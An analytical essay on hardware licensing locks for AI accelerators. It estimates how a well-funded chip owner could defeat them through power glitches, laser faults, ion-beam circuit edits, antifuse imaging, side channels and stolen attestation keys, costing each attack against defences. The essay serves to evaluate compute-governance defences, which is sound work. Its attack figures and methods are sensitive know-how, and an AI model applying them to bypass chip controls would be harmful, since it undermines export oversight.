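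The Xbox One's lock held for twelve years, which is longer than the useful life of any AI chip. But that is weak evidence of how long a well-funded team would have needed to break it. An old console is worth perhaps a few hundred dollars to its hacker, while Petrie assumes an adversary with a billion dollars to spend on chips worth $25,000 each.

Gaasedelen also needed only two errors per startup, after which the console ran any code it received until someone switched it off. Under Petrie's design, the owner would need at least one error in nearly every block, and all of them again when the allowance ran out.

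### A thousand errors every half day

IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI countermeasures* (2025) measured how much glitch detectors help. The engineers ran a simple loop on the RP2350, disturbed its power supply about 30 times a second, and counted the errors that no detector flagged. The table applies their best rates to a hypothetical accelerator whose owner attacks 1,000 blocks one after another and can retry without penalty.

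| Detector setting | Undetected errors per attempt | Time to defeat 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 14% | 4 minutes |
| Second-highest sensitivity | 7% | 8 minutes |
| Highest sensitivity | 0.00016% | 8 months |

If a license lasts twelve hours and the chip has 1,000 blocks, the owner has to defeat each block in about 43 seconds to keep the chip running. When failed attempts carry no penalty, 1,000 blocks aren't enough, because even a 1% success rate would get the owner through them all in less than an hour. Good detectors reverse this result. On the RP2350, the highest setting would delay the owner by less than six hours on average at a single check, but the total delay over a thousand checks would be far longer than the license lasts.

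These are laboratory rates for a test program that gave the attacker many chances, and IOActive expects a real attack on the RP2350's power supply to be much slower. But the detectors did not detect Cullen's attack, and Muench found conditions in which they worked poorly, so the eight months in the table are not guaranteed.

In practice, retrying could undo the owner's progress. IOActive's successful disturbances were just short of the strength that crashed the chip. If a crash reset a locked accelerator, it would erase the allowances of all the blocks the owner had already defeated. Petrie also wants each block to have its own glitch detector, which would reset the block's allowance when it sensed an attack. At the highest setting on the RP2350, a disturbance nearly always triggered all four detectors. If the blocks' detectors behaved the same way, one failed attempt through the shared supply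 would lock the whole chip again. The owner would then have to defeat all the blocks without one detected failure, which puts the odds back close to *q*ᴺ.

The owner's best response is to make many blocks fail at the same moment. If all the blocks checked their licenses at the same time, one well-timed drop in voltage could affect hundreds of them. Petrie proposes that each block wait a random time before its critical checks. Experience with the Xbox One and the RP2350 suggests that random delays are a weak defense for a single target, since the attacker can wait for a lucky attempt or measure the delay. They should work better across a thousand blocks, because one disturbance would have to match a thousand different delays. But the delays must be random, and if they came from the same source as the nonces, an owner who had already locked the ring oscillators together might weaken both.

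Sensitive detectors can disrupt lawful owners' work through false alarms. If the detector in each block raised a false alarm only once in a thousand years, a data center with 10,000 chips of 1,000 blocks each would still have about 27 a day, and each would stop part of a chip until a new license arrived. Accelerators also cause sharp changes in their own supply voltage when they start and finish heavy work, so a detector has to distinguish these changes from an attack. The RP2350 draws far less power, so it isn't evidence of how well a detector could do this on an accelerator.

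### Aiming at one block at a time

A laser or an electromagnetic probe can disturb one block of the chip without the others detecting it. Petrie's argument that glitches are "usually unreliable" is weakest for these attacks. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux tested a dedicated security chip that withstood single laser faults. But with two successive pulses they extracted its protected data at a 99% success rate, and they could repeat the attack within a day.

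Petrie's covert project could afford to try this. A €1,000 laser for each of 10,000 chips would cost €10 million, about 1% of its budget. The lasers would also have to move accurately from block to block, which would raise the price. But even $50,000 systems would use only half the budget, leaving enough for 10,000 chips at $25,000 each.

The small size of the transistors is a more serious obstacle. Silicon is transparent only to infrared light, which a lens can't focus to a spot much smaller than a micrometer across. The H100 has about 100 transistors in every square micrometer, so one laser pulse would disturb at least dozens of them. Liu and colleagues cite experiments that changed single bits, with some limitations, in chips with 45-nanometer features, and the transistors on an AI accelerator are much smaller. But an attacker may not need to change only one bit. A block of 40,000 transistors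 would be about 20 micrometers across, so an attacker could still choose which part of the block to disturb.

An accelerator's cooler also obstructs the attack, because it normally presses against the back of the die, where the light would have to enter. The owner could remove the cooler and run the chip slowly during the attack, but would have to put it back without cutting the power, then repeat the process before the allowance ran out. This might be feasible for a few chips in a laboratory, but it is hard to imagine in a working data center with 10,000 of them, unless the owner built lasers into the cooling system.

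The easiest attack to spread would use software alone. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes how researchers caused errors on a graphics processor by setting combinations of voltage and frequency outside its specifications. They needed no laser or probe, so repeating the attack on another processor would cost almost nothing. The errors affected ordinary calculations and sometimes made an image classifier give wrong answers. Nobody has shown that the same method can make a processor accept a false signature.

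A fully locked chip would be harder to attack this way, because it can't run the owner's programs. But the small processor that carries nonces in and out would still be working, and a lawful customer's chip would be running normally when it renewed its license. The manufacturer could build voltage and frequency limits into the silicon. An owner who replaced the board's regulators could still supply a voltage outside those limits, so the blocks would need to detect it themselves.

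No one appears to have published a test of any of these attacks against a lock on a modern AI accelerator. The most useful test would measure how many blocks a single disturbance of the shared power supply can unlock at once. A manufacturer could run it on a test chip with a few dozen blocks, long before committing to a full accelerator.

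## Rewiring the chip with an ion beam

Rewiring a security block with a focused ion beam is permanent, whereas the effect of a laser pulse or a voltage drop wears off, so the owner has to repeat those attacks whenever the allowance runs out. According to Petrie, an owner might use the beam to send signals around the block or to fix it in the state that means "licensed", after which the block would never need another license.

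The beam is a narrow stream of charged atoms, usually gallium. It knocks atoms loose where it hits the chip, so it can drill a hole or cut a wire. It can also add material if the operator lets a suitable gas into the chamber. The beam breaks the gas down and leaves a conducting film of tungsten or platinum, or an insulating film of silicon dioxide.

### Why chip makers do this to their own chips

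In April 1989 Intel demonstrated its new 486 processor at a trade show. Its engineers had used an ion beam to cut a wire in every chip on the stage and add a tungsten connection 400 micrometers long. The chips did not work at all without these changes, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a 2011 account by Livengood, Tan and other Intel engineers. Chip makers have used ion beams to debug new products ever since.

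The alternative is to correct the design and manufacture the chip again. According to EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), this costs $5 million to $10 million and takes six to eight weeks, while an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes a few hours. EAG sells edits, so these figures are partly advertising. The company also offers to repeat a successful edit on hundreds of chips, which its clients can test or show to customers.

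Companies therefore already edit chips by the hundred, but under easier conditions than an owner breaking a lock would face. Their clients supply the design and need the chips for tests and demonstrations. The owner would have no help from the designer and would need chips that can run at full load for months.

### Finding the right spot

An editing machine normally lays the designer's layout files over its image of the chip to find the part it has to change. The owner of a locked accelerator would have to steal those files or reconstruct them from the chip.

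Reconstruction is slow because the features are small. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a microscope can image the circuits through the back of the die. But even special lenses pressed against the silicon can only distinguish details down to about 100 to 150 nanometers, according to *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016). The narrowest wires in the 45-nanometer chip it studied were 65 nanometers wide, and an H100's are far narrower. The paper estimates that scanning one square centimeter would take between 10 billion and a trillion measurements, and an H100 die covers about eight square centimeters.

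An owner with spare chips could instead grind some of them down layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips in much the same way, as a defense, to look for hidden changes. If auditors can do this, a well-funded owner probably can too. The owner would also have to map the wiring only once, because it is the same in every chip of a given design.

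An earlier attack on a security chip suggests how long the research might take. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky used ion-beam edits and tiny electrical probes to defeat an Infineon chip of a type found in computers and satellite-television cards. This took months, according to *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency wallet maker Tangem. An accelerator is much larger and denser, but a project with a billion dollars could afford months or even a year of research.

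### Front or back

A chip's transistors are at the surface of the silicon, and the wires that connect them are in layers on top, on the side called the front. By 2011 chips had more than ten of these layers, and Livengood and colleagues called it "virtually impossible" to reach the transistors' signals from that side. An accelerator's front also faces down into its package, so the owner would have to detach the die before working from that side.

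The back of the chip is plain silicon. Toolmakers introduced the first machine for editing from the back in 1996, with an infrared microscope for navigation. The owner would remove the cooler, thin the silicon, and dig until only a few hundred nanometers remained above the circuits. Livengood and colleagues wrote that the beam then had to make a hole less than 100 nanometers wide and stop within 20 nanometers of the right depth.

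Intel engineers later used a beam of neon to dig through the back of a 22-nanometer chip, precisely enough to stop at the transistors (Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*).

The circuits around the hole must also keep working. A slip can break a neighboring wire, connect two wires that should be separate, or let current leak between them. Ions that miss or pass through the target can also damage transistors without visibly breaking anything. Engineers measure this damage by checking whether nearby ring oscillators have changed speed. An accelerator has less than a nanosecond for each step of a calculation, so an edit that slows a circuit could still cause errors.

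Petrie's tight layout, with security transistors right beside essential ones, would make such damage more likely. EAG says it can edit even the most advanced chips if it can find a spot with enough clearance. EAG's clients have no reason to eliminate such spots, but a designer who wants to stop edits can try to leave none near a security block.

Digging also removes silicon that helps carry heat away. This hardly matters for a chip on a test bench, but an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts. Trenches above a thousand blocks might create hot spots that shorten the chip's life, though nobody seems to have tested this.

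### A narrow beam makes a wider hole

Much of the argument over whether ion beams can edit modern chips is about resolution. In the LessWrong discussion about putting the license check on the accelerator's own die, an engineer who posts as jonathan h wrote that gallium edits can go down to about 7 nanometers and helium edits to 1 or 2. Those figures are reasonable for the beam's width, but the holes it makes are wider.

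| Ion | Width of the beam | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | under 7 nm | holes about 100 nm wide |
| Neon | 2–4 nm | trenches 14 nm wide |
| Helium | 0.5 nm | structures just under 10 nm, in thin films |

The gallium beam width comes from Livengood and colleagues. The hole size comes from EAG, which describes it as the smallest possible with equipment available in 2020. The neon trenches and the helium beam width come from *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field. Helium's record for cutting comes from an abstract for the *AVS 61st International Symposium & Exhibition* and was set on films such as gold and graphene, which are much easier to cut cleanly than a finished chip.

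A hole is wider than the beam partly because the ions scatter and knock atoms loose to the sides. Deep holes are especially hard to keep narrow. EAG can drill holes up to about 20 times as deep as they are wide, so reaching a target 2 micrometers down requires a hole at least 100 nanometers across.

The finer beams have other drawbacks. The strongest neon beam carries less than a thousandth of the current of a commercial gallium beam and removes material correspondingly slowly, according to *Nonlinear quantum processes in superconducting resonators terminated by neon-focused-ion-beam-fabricated superconducting nanowires* (2020). Höflich and colleagues write that helium and neon can also form gas bubbles and cause defects far below the surface they are cutting. A laboratory can save time by removing most of the material with gallium and finishing with the finer beam, but using two beams adds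 chances to misalign them.

The engineer's comment also wrongly says that the chipmaker TSMC makes the H100 on its "3nm" process. TSMC makes it on 4N, a version of its 5-nanometer generation customized for Nvidia. These names are brands, and no part of the chip is actually 3 or 5 nanometers wide. The finest wires in the 5-nanometer generation repeat about every 28 nanometers, rather than the 24 given in the comment, and this wider spacing makes the attacker's job slightly easier.

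A 100-nanometer hole would still cut across three or four of those wires, while a 14-nanometer trench cut with a neon beam is about as wide as one of them. This partly supports Petrie's argument that chips below 7 nanometers have features too small for the most common editing tools. But the argument applies only to those tools, and EAG reports successful edits on 7-nanometer chips, so small features make an edit slower and riskier but not impossible.

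### What one edit costs

In the same discussion, Nesov argued against editing 10,000 chips both because their wiring is buried and because the edited chips would have to run for weeks in a data center without further attention.

The engineer, jonathan h, estimated that an edit would probably cost less than $1,000. University laboratories rent out ion-beam machines for $100 to $350 an hour, and one edit takes less than an hour. Preparing a single chip takes about a day. The attacker could avoid the layers of wiring by working from the back of the chip.

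This engineer works for TamperSec, which sells protective enclosures for AI hardware and so benefits if attacks on unprotected chips look cheap. The estimate also has a weak basis. The day of preparation comes from a paper on using the beam to read the RP2350's memory, which didn't involve changing any circuits. When another participant pointed this out, the engineer agreed but stood by the cost estimate because both jobs use the same kind of machine. However, the machine that a university rents out for $100 an hour may not be able to edit an H100.

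The estimate is the price of one edit on one chip, but Nesov was talking about many edits on each of 10,000 chips. So even if the estimate is right, it doesn't refute Nesov.

In a comment posted by May 2025, the engineer mentioned mentoring a research project that would calculate the cost of specific attacks more accurately, and expected results in two to three months. No such study appears to have come out since, so the best available estimate is still simple arithmetic on the figures in the thread.

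### Ten million edits

If a single one-hour edit could unlock a chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 10,000 machine-hours and cost $1 million to $3.5 million. Preparing the chips one at a time would take 10,000 days of work, or about a year for 40 technicians. The expense would be small compared with the chips' $250 million price. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to prevent a single edit from unlocking a chip.

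If each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed one edit, editing the same chips would take ten million machine-hours. That would require about 1,140 machines running day and night for a year and cost $1 billion to $3.5 billion in rent. Each chip would spend six weeks under the beam.

The edits would ruin some chips. Nobody has published a success rate for repeated edits on a chip like the H100. If 99.9% of edits work and any failure ruins the chip, only about 37% of chips would survive 1,000 edits, so the owner would have to start with more than 27,000 chips to end up with 10,000. The table includes these losses at $25,000 per chip.

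| Edits per chip | Chips that survive | Machine-hours for 10,000 working chips | Machine rental | Total with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 10,000 | $1–3.5 million | $0.25 billion |
| 10 | 99% | 101,000 | $10–35 million | $0.26–0.29 billion |
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 million | $110–390 million | $0.39–0.66 billion |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27 million | $2.7–9.5 billion | $3.4–10.2 billion |

At 1,000 edits, each working chip costs $340,000 to $1 million, about 14 to 40 times its normal price. The owner could reduce this cost by testing chips along the way and abandoning the ruined ones. If the owner noticed every failure immediately, the 27 million hours would fall to 17 million, still too many for a billion-dollar budget.

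Ansari's judgment that editing thousands of chips is economically implausible therefore depends on how many edits each chip needs. It holds for 1,000 edits, but the billion-dollar project could afford between 170 and 410 per chip, depending on the rental price. Defeating a lock with 1,000 blocks would exceed the budget by a factor of about three to ten, which is a fairly thin margin for a calculation with so many guesses in it.

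A large project would probably buy its machines, because renting one all year at $100 an hour would cost $876,000. If, again for illustration, the work took three years and each machine cost $1 million, the owner would need about 1,000 machines, and the machines and chips together would cost $1.7 billion.

Staff would then be the bigger obstacle. EAG says that the tools are not fully automatic and that success depends on the operator's experience, such as in judging when the beam has cut through a layer. Running 1,000 machines day and night with one operator each would take about 4,500 people. A state might be able to train them, but a clandestine project could hardly recruit that many specialists, or buy that many machines, without anyone noticing. After three years, its chips would also have lost most of their value relative to newer ones.

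### What would make it cheaper

The cheapest way to avoid editing each block separately is to find one edit that disables many. If changing a shared reset line disabled all of them, for instance, the cost would drop from the last row of the table to the first. A designer can look for such weaknesses by studying the chip's design, and this check is probably worth more than adding another thousand blocks.

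The second danger is that automation could make edits faster. An hour may be a fair estimate for an isolated edit, but part of that time goes on loading the chip and finding the place to edit. Both would be quicker for the thousandth edit on a chip than for the first. If the average time per edit fell to six minutes, with the same 99.9% success rate, 10,000 working chips would cost $0.95 billion to $1.6 billion. If the success rate also rose to 99.99%, they would cost $0.39 billion to $0.66 billion, well within the project's budget.

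The designer could respond by using 10,000 blocks instead of 1,000, which would cancel out both improvements and return the total to $3.4 billion or more. Petrie's duplicate counters would help too, if the owner had to make two edits to defeat each block.

Höflich and colleagues describe a prototype that splits an ion beam into 43,000 smaller beams, each controlled separately. The machine's lenses shrink the whole pattern 200 times, so an array of beams two centimeters across would land on a patch of the chip only a tenth of a millimeter wide. A thousand blocks spread evenly over an H100 would be nearly a millimeter apart, so the prototype could speed up the work on one block but could not reach two at once. The commercial version uses electrons and makes the masks for printing chips.

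An owner who could use a partly locked chip would need fewer edits and could survive more mistakes.

Petrie also suggests hiding some blocks where a beam can't easily reach them, such as in the bottom layer of the memory stacks beside the processor. The owner would have to get through the several memory chips above that layer without breaking the memory. But a memory stack is a separate component, so an owner who could obtain compatible stacks without locks might replace the originals. These blocks would therefore be a useful addition to those on the main die but a poor substitute for them.

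### Better tools and a harder target

Chip makers need ion-beam editing for their own debugging, so toolmakers keep improving it. In 2011 Livengood and colleagues wrote that the challenges of coming chip generations seemed "nearly insurmountable". They expected to need beams about 1 nanometer wide and machines that drifted by less than 2 or 3 nanometers a minute. Nine years later, EAG was advertising edits on 7-nanometer chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that access is getting easier too, and that larger chips can make attacks harder to carry out but also harder to detect. A lock that is too expensive to edit when the chip goes on sale may be cheaper to edit five years later, although the chip will be worth much less by then.

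A change in chip manufacturing is making this attack harder. Chips have traditionally received power through the same wiring layers that carry signals, which leaves the back of the die bare. Some manufacturers are now moving the power wiring to the back, mainly to save space and reduce voltage losses. Intel's 18A process does this, and the first 18A processors, Panther Lake, reached buyers around the start of 2026. TSMC planned to start production with its own version, A16, in the second half of 2026.

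Such a chip would have metal on both sides of the transistors. Infrared light doesn't pass through metal, so the power wiring would also obstruct microscopes and laser attacks. Severing it could cut power to the surrounding circuits. The TamperSec engineer who recommends attacking from the back acknowledged that the wiring might make this approach harder within two to six years.

The protection would be incomplete, because power lines have gaps between them and manufacturers will want some way to debug these chips. The AI chips that smugglers trade today also lack it. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips have no power wiring on the back, and neither does the Rubin generation of 2026, which uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process. But a hardware lock designed now would take years to reach the market, and by then it could be on chips whose backs are already covered.

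## Designs that keep a secret on the chip

An attacker can use an ion beam to read a chip as well as rewire it. Petrie's main block stores only the authorizer's public key, so an attacker would learn nothing useful by reading it or measuring its power use.

The drawback is that the block can't prove which chip it is on. Petrie suggests that blocks might one day sign a log of the computations they allowed, which would show an auditor what the chip had been doing. But each block would need a private key to sign the log.

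Licensing alone may not require such proof if the authorizer signs a block's serial number together with its nonce. A better reason to store secrets is that public-key cryptography might fail. Someone with a large quantum computer could work out the authorizer's private key from the public one, then sign licenses for every chip that uses that public key. Petrie therefore proposes adding some blocks that share a secret with the authorizer.

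### A key that both sides hold

In the first variant, the factory writes a 256-bit key into each block's antifuses, and the authorizer keeps a copy. The block draws a random nonce as before. The authorizer encrypts the nonce with AES-256, a standard cipher in which both sides use the same key, and the result is the license. The block also encrypts the nonce and accepts the license if the two results match. No known quantum attack comes close to breaking AES-256.

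Petrie wants each block to have its own key. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authorizer's copies of the keys would fit in 32 gigabytes.

This block has the same weakness as robo's toll units, in that the correct answer exists on the chip. An owner who could read it from the comparison circuit would have a valid license without learning the key.

Petrie gives the size of an AES circuit with side-channel protection as 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process. This must be a mistake, because that area holds only a few dozen logic gates and the circuit needs thousands. The conclusion that the blocks would take up little space still holds. If each AES block needed 40,000 transistors, like Petrie's main block, 20,000 AES blocks would use only 1% of an H100's transistors.

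### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

Manufacturers have long sold antifuses as a safe place for keys. A written antifuse differs from a blank one only by a break in an insulating layer about a nanometer thick, and an ordinary electron microscope can't show the break. An attacker could cut out each bit and examine it under a more powerful microscope, but at about $3,000 per sample, reading a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars.

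*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to extract a secret from a chip. The attack was IOActive's winning entry in the RP2350 contest. The team ground away most of the wiring above the chip's antifuse memory and scanned the memory with an ion beam. The beam leaves an electric charge that drains away through written bits but not blank ones, so the two differ in brightness in the resulting image.

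The team read a section of 4,096 bits in about an hour, after roughly a day of preparation. They had already used another three days and two test chips to work out where each bit was. A suitable machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy or about $200 an hour to rent.

The images show bits in pairs, revealing whether at least one bit in a pair is written but not which one. That exposes a key if each of its bits is paired with a blank one. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each bit beside its opposite, so every pair looks the same. In case someone learns to tell the two bits in a pair apart, it also recommends storing a larger block of data this way and computing the key from it with a hash function.

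Zonenberg and colleagues expect the method to work on many other antifuse memories, though they tested only the RP2350's. That chip's 40-nanometer features are much larger than those of an AI accelerator, so reading an accelerator's antifuses would probably be harder.

The attack also destroys the chip, so it threatens the lock mainly if many chips share a key. It is more useful for faking attestation, because the owner can keep signing statements as if they came from the destroyed chip.

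Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to assume that any memory is unreadable. They recommend giving each device its own key or using public-key cryptography, so that no valuable long-term secret has to be on the chip. Petrie's main block already follows this advice.

### Secrets that leak from a working chip

An owner who wants to unlock a chip needs to extract its secrets without damaging it. One way is a side-channel attack, in which the attacker infers a secret from physical traces of a calculation, such as the chip's power use or radio emissions. These traces vary slightly with the data being processed, so the attacker can record many runs and look for patterns that reveal the key.

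The main defense is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts so that no single measurement depends on the whole value. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered a prize for breaking a masked AES program. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won after almost six months. The company then made the task easier by turning off a second defense, which shuffles the order of operations, and later extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. In its own tests, Raspberry Pi could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not significantly narrow down a normal key.

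This is encouraging, but the prize was only $20,000, and one reader commented that it was far too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

A block could also limit how often an attacker can measure it. Suppose an attack needs a million measurements of each key. At 1,000 license attempts a second, the owner could extract the keys of 1,000 blocks, one after another, in about 12 days. If each block accepted only one attempt a second, this would take about 32 years. Measuring many blocks at once would be faster, but their signals would interfere with one another.

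Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used a laser to recover a 128-bit secret from the revised RP2350, which Raspberry Pi had strengthened after the first contest. The chip's glitch detectors were at their highest setting and its debugging functions had been permanently disabled, but the laser turned debugging back on for one of the processor's cores. Plin then restarted the chip in a recovery mode that stops before the firmware hides the secret.

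Most of the difficulty was in finding where to aim the laser. Transistors give off faint infrared light when they switch, so Plin photographed the chip while it repeatedly changed the settings that control debugging. Five sets of images, each with about 11 hours of exposure, narrowed the laser scan to 0.006% of the chip's logic area. The two sensitive spots were 1.7 micrometers apart. The setup cost about $250,000, and Plin tested only one chip.

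The attack defeated the circuits that controlled read access to the antifuses, although the antifuses themselves resisted it. A security block could avoid this weakness if it had no connection for reading out its key. But factories normally need a way to test memory, so the designer would have to permanently disable that test access before the chip left the factory.

### Fingerprints instead of stored keys

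A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number. Two transistors with the same design never behave identically, so a circuit that compares many of them produces a different number on every chip. The chip can regenerate its key from this number each time it powers on instead of storing it, so the antifuses hold no key for an ion beam to read.

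*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of PUF. A "weak" PUF produces only one or a few values, which serve as keys. Many commercial devices already use weak PUFs. A "strong" PUF gives a different response to each of a huge number of inputs, called challenges.

A strong PUF could be used for Petrie's third type of block, which uses no cryptography, but the chip's owner might learn to predict its responses. The factory would record many challenges and responses before shipping the chip, and each license would contain the response to a new challenge. Each license would therefore give the owner another example of how the circuit behaves. According to Bellemare, attackers have used machine learning to predict strong PUFs' responses from such examples, and nobody has yet shown a strong PUF to be secure.

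Weak PUFs avoid this problem because they don't reveal their responses, so one could supply the key for an AES block. But heat and voltage affect the PUF's output, and a single wrong bit in the key would make the block reject valid licenses. Designers add error correction to prevent this. In an accelerator's lock, the error correction would have to work across thousands of blocks on a chip whose temperature changes constantly.

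Some PUFs are based on breaks in an insulating layer. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) argues that its design is harder to image than an ordinary antifuse because some of the breaks are only partial, but concedes that a very resourceful attacker might still detect them. The paper appeared before the ion-beam attack on the RP2350, so its argument needs to be tested against that attack.

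Once the chip is powered on, a key from a PUF is as vulnerable to side-channel and laser attacks as any other key. PUFs therefore help most against an owner who takes chips apart, but giving each chip a unique key already makes that attack unprofitable.

### The block without cryptography

Petrie's version of the block without cryptography uses antifuses instead of a PUF. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authorizer a copy. The nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license must contain those bits. Each license lasts a month, and Petrie allows for 100 licenses over five years. The owner sees every license and so can learn up to 5,000 of the bits.

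Petrie reasons that an owner who knows half of the bits must guess the other 25 in a license, which takes about 2²⁵ tries. At one try a second, that would take a little over a year.

This is too optimistic if the block draws a new nonce after every guess. Some nonces will happen to ask mostly for bits that the owner already knows, which makes them much easier to guess. For each bit, the owner has a 1/2 chance of knowing it and otherwise a 1/2 chance of guessing it, so the overall chance of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is

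(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one try a second, the owner would need about 20 days on average.

On the other hand, 100 random nonces would not reveal 5,000 different bits, because they would sometimes ask for the same bit again. The share revealed would be

1 − (1 − 50/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance of getting each bit right is then about 70%, and the average time about 2.2 years. Petrie's estimate of one year falls between the two results, but the owner may be able to influence which one applies. If the block offers a new nonce on request, the owner could ask for licenses only on nonces that select mostly unrevealed bits. At one nonce a second, this would raise the known share to about 48% over the 100 licenses and reduce the average time to about five weeks.

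Restarts matter even more. Petrie assumes that chips rarely restart, since every restart uses up a license and reveals more bits.

| Licenses in five years | Bits known | Average time to guess a license |
|---|---|---|
| 100, without overlap | 50% | 20 days |
| 100, at random | 39% | 2.2 years |
| 260 (one restart a week), at random | 73% | 25 minutes |

These times are for one block, but an owner could attack all the blocks on a chip at once, because each runs its own delay. In the 20-day case, the last of 1,000 blocks would open after about five months. The blocks that opened earlier would keep their allowance while they waited, since it counts operations rather than time.

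The owner can also shorten the one-second delay by speeding up the clock, because the block has to measure the delay with a clock that the owner supplies. This only works up to a point, since the circuit stops working if the clock runs too fast. If the owner instead induced an error that skipped the delay, the 20 days would shrink to about two seconds at a million tries a second.

A larger secret and more bits per license would fix most of this. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 bits per license, an owner who knew half of the secret bits would need about 99,000 years at one try a second. Without the delay, at a million tries a second, it would still take about five weeks. But 1,000 blocks of this size would need 20 million antifuses, about as many as 200 RP2350s contain. The authorizer should also limit the number of licenses it issues for each block, because no secret of this kind stays safe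 under unlimited use.

A few such blocks could be a useful backup if someone broke the cryptography in all the others. If they were the main lock, they would take up more space and weaken with every license.

### Stealing the key that vouches for a machine

Attestation always depends on a secret signing key. In confidential computing, a cloud customer checks a machine's signed report before sending the machine any data. This separates control of the chip from control of the data, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains.

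In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on this system. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | access to memory protected by Intel and AMD |
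| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

WireTap only reads the memory traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to Keysight (2025), the researchers wrote known values to memory, recorded the ciphertext for each, and used these pairs as a dictionary. This gave them the key that signs a machine's attestation reports. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that getting the key took 45 minutes.

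Battering RAM interferes with the traffic instead. Its interposer redirects memory addresses, which according to Intel (2025) let the researchers read and write memory that Intel's protection should have blocked them from accessing. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the same device works against AMD's protection.

The third attack, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), brought the method to newer servers. According to the paper, earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, even though AMD had added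 a feature to stop similar attacks by software.

The encryption was weak because Intel gave up some guarantees to protect up to a terabyte of memory. Its earlier version for personal computers, which also prevented replays, covered only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption on existing processors.

### What the attack did to Nvidia's attestation

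A customer who rents an Nvidia chip for confidential computing checks two reports. On the Blackwell generation, the processor issues one attesting to the virtual machine and the Nvidia chip issues one attesting to itself, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and used a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The software they tested accepted the pair, so they could run AI work without protection while appearing to have Nvidia's protection. The two reports did not prove that the processor and the Nvidia chip were in the same machine.

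But the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. The interposer works on memory modules that plug into a server, whereas an H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor and is much harder to reach. The attack shows that an owner can misuse a genuine Nvidia report, but not that an owner can forge one.

*TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) states that the new research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. The attacks are also out of scope for Nvidia's confidential computing mode.

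That is defensible where a cloud company guards the building, but in chip licensing an owner with physical access is the main adversary.

### A software attack on AMD's reports

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted, without physical tools, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. The secret let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

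AMD had designed these processors so that old firmware could not impersonate newer firmware. Each processor derives a key for each firmware version by repeatedly applying a one-way hash function to a secret number. The older the firmware, the more times the processor hashes the number. Old firmware can't reverse the hashing to obtain a newer version's key, but anyone who has the secret number can calculate every version's key.

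Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the processor's security controller by exploiting a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without giving details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the secret but had not properly blocked writing to them. Being able to write to the fuses was enough to recover the secret. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this design.

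The result makes attestation weaker proof that an owner has installed licensing firmware. On a chip with a flaw like Milan's, an owner could keep the old firmware and send a valid report that the new firmware is installed.

### What a report from a hostile owner can prove

Suppose a government keeps a list of 10,000 exported chips and sends each one a fresh random number to sign every week. A correct reply proves that someone used that chip's key after the number arrived, but not where the chip is. An owner who had secretly sold the chips abroad could forward the numbers to the buyer and return the signatures.

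If the owner could extract the keys, they could answer without the chips. At WireTap's rate of 45 minutes per key, ten sets of equipment could copy 10,000 keys in about a month. Nobody has published a comparable attack on an AI accelerator, so this figure illustrates the risk of keeping keys on chips and is not an estimate for the H100.

The report's information about firmware comes from the chip, so it is only as reliable as the chip. It is good evidence if the owner can't break the chip's root of trust, and most ordinary companies probably can't. It is weak evidence if the owner is Petrie's billion-dollar project, particularly if the government can't inspect the hardware.

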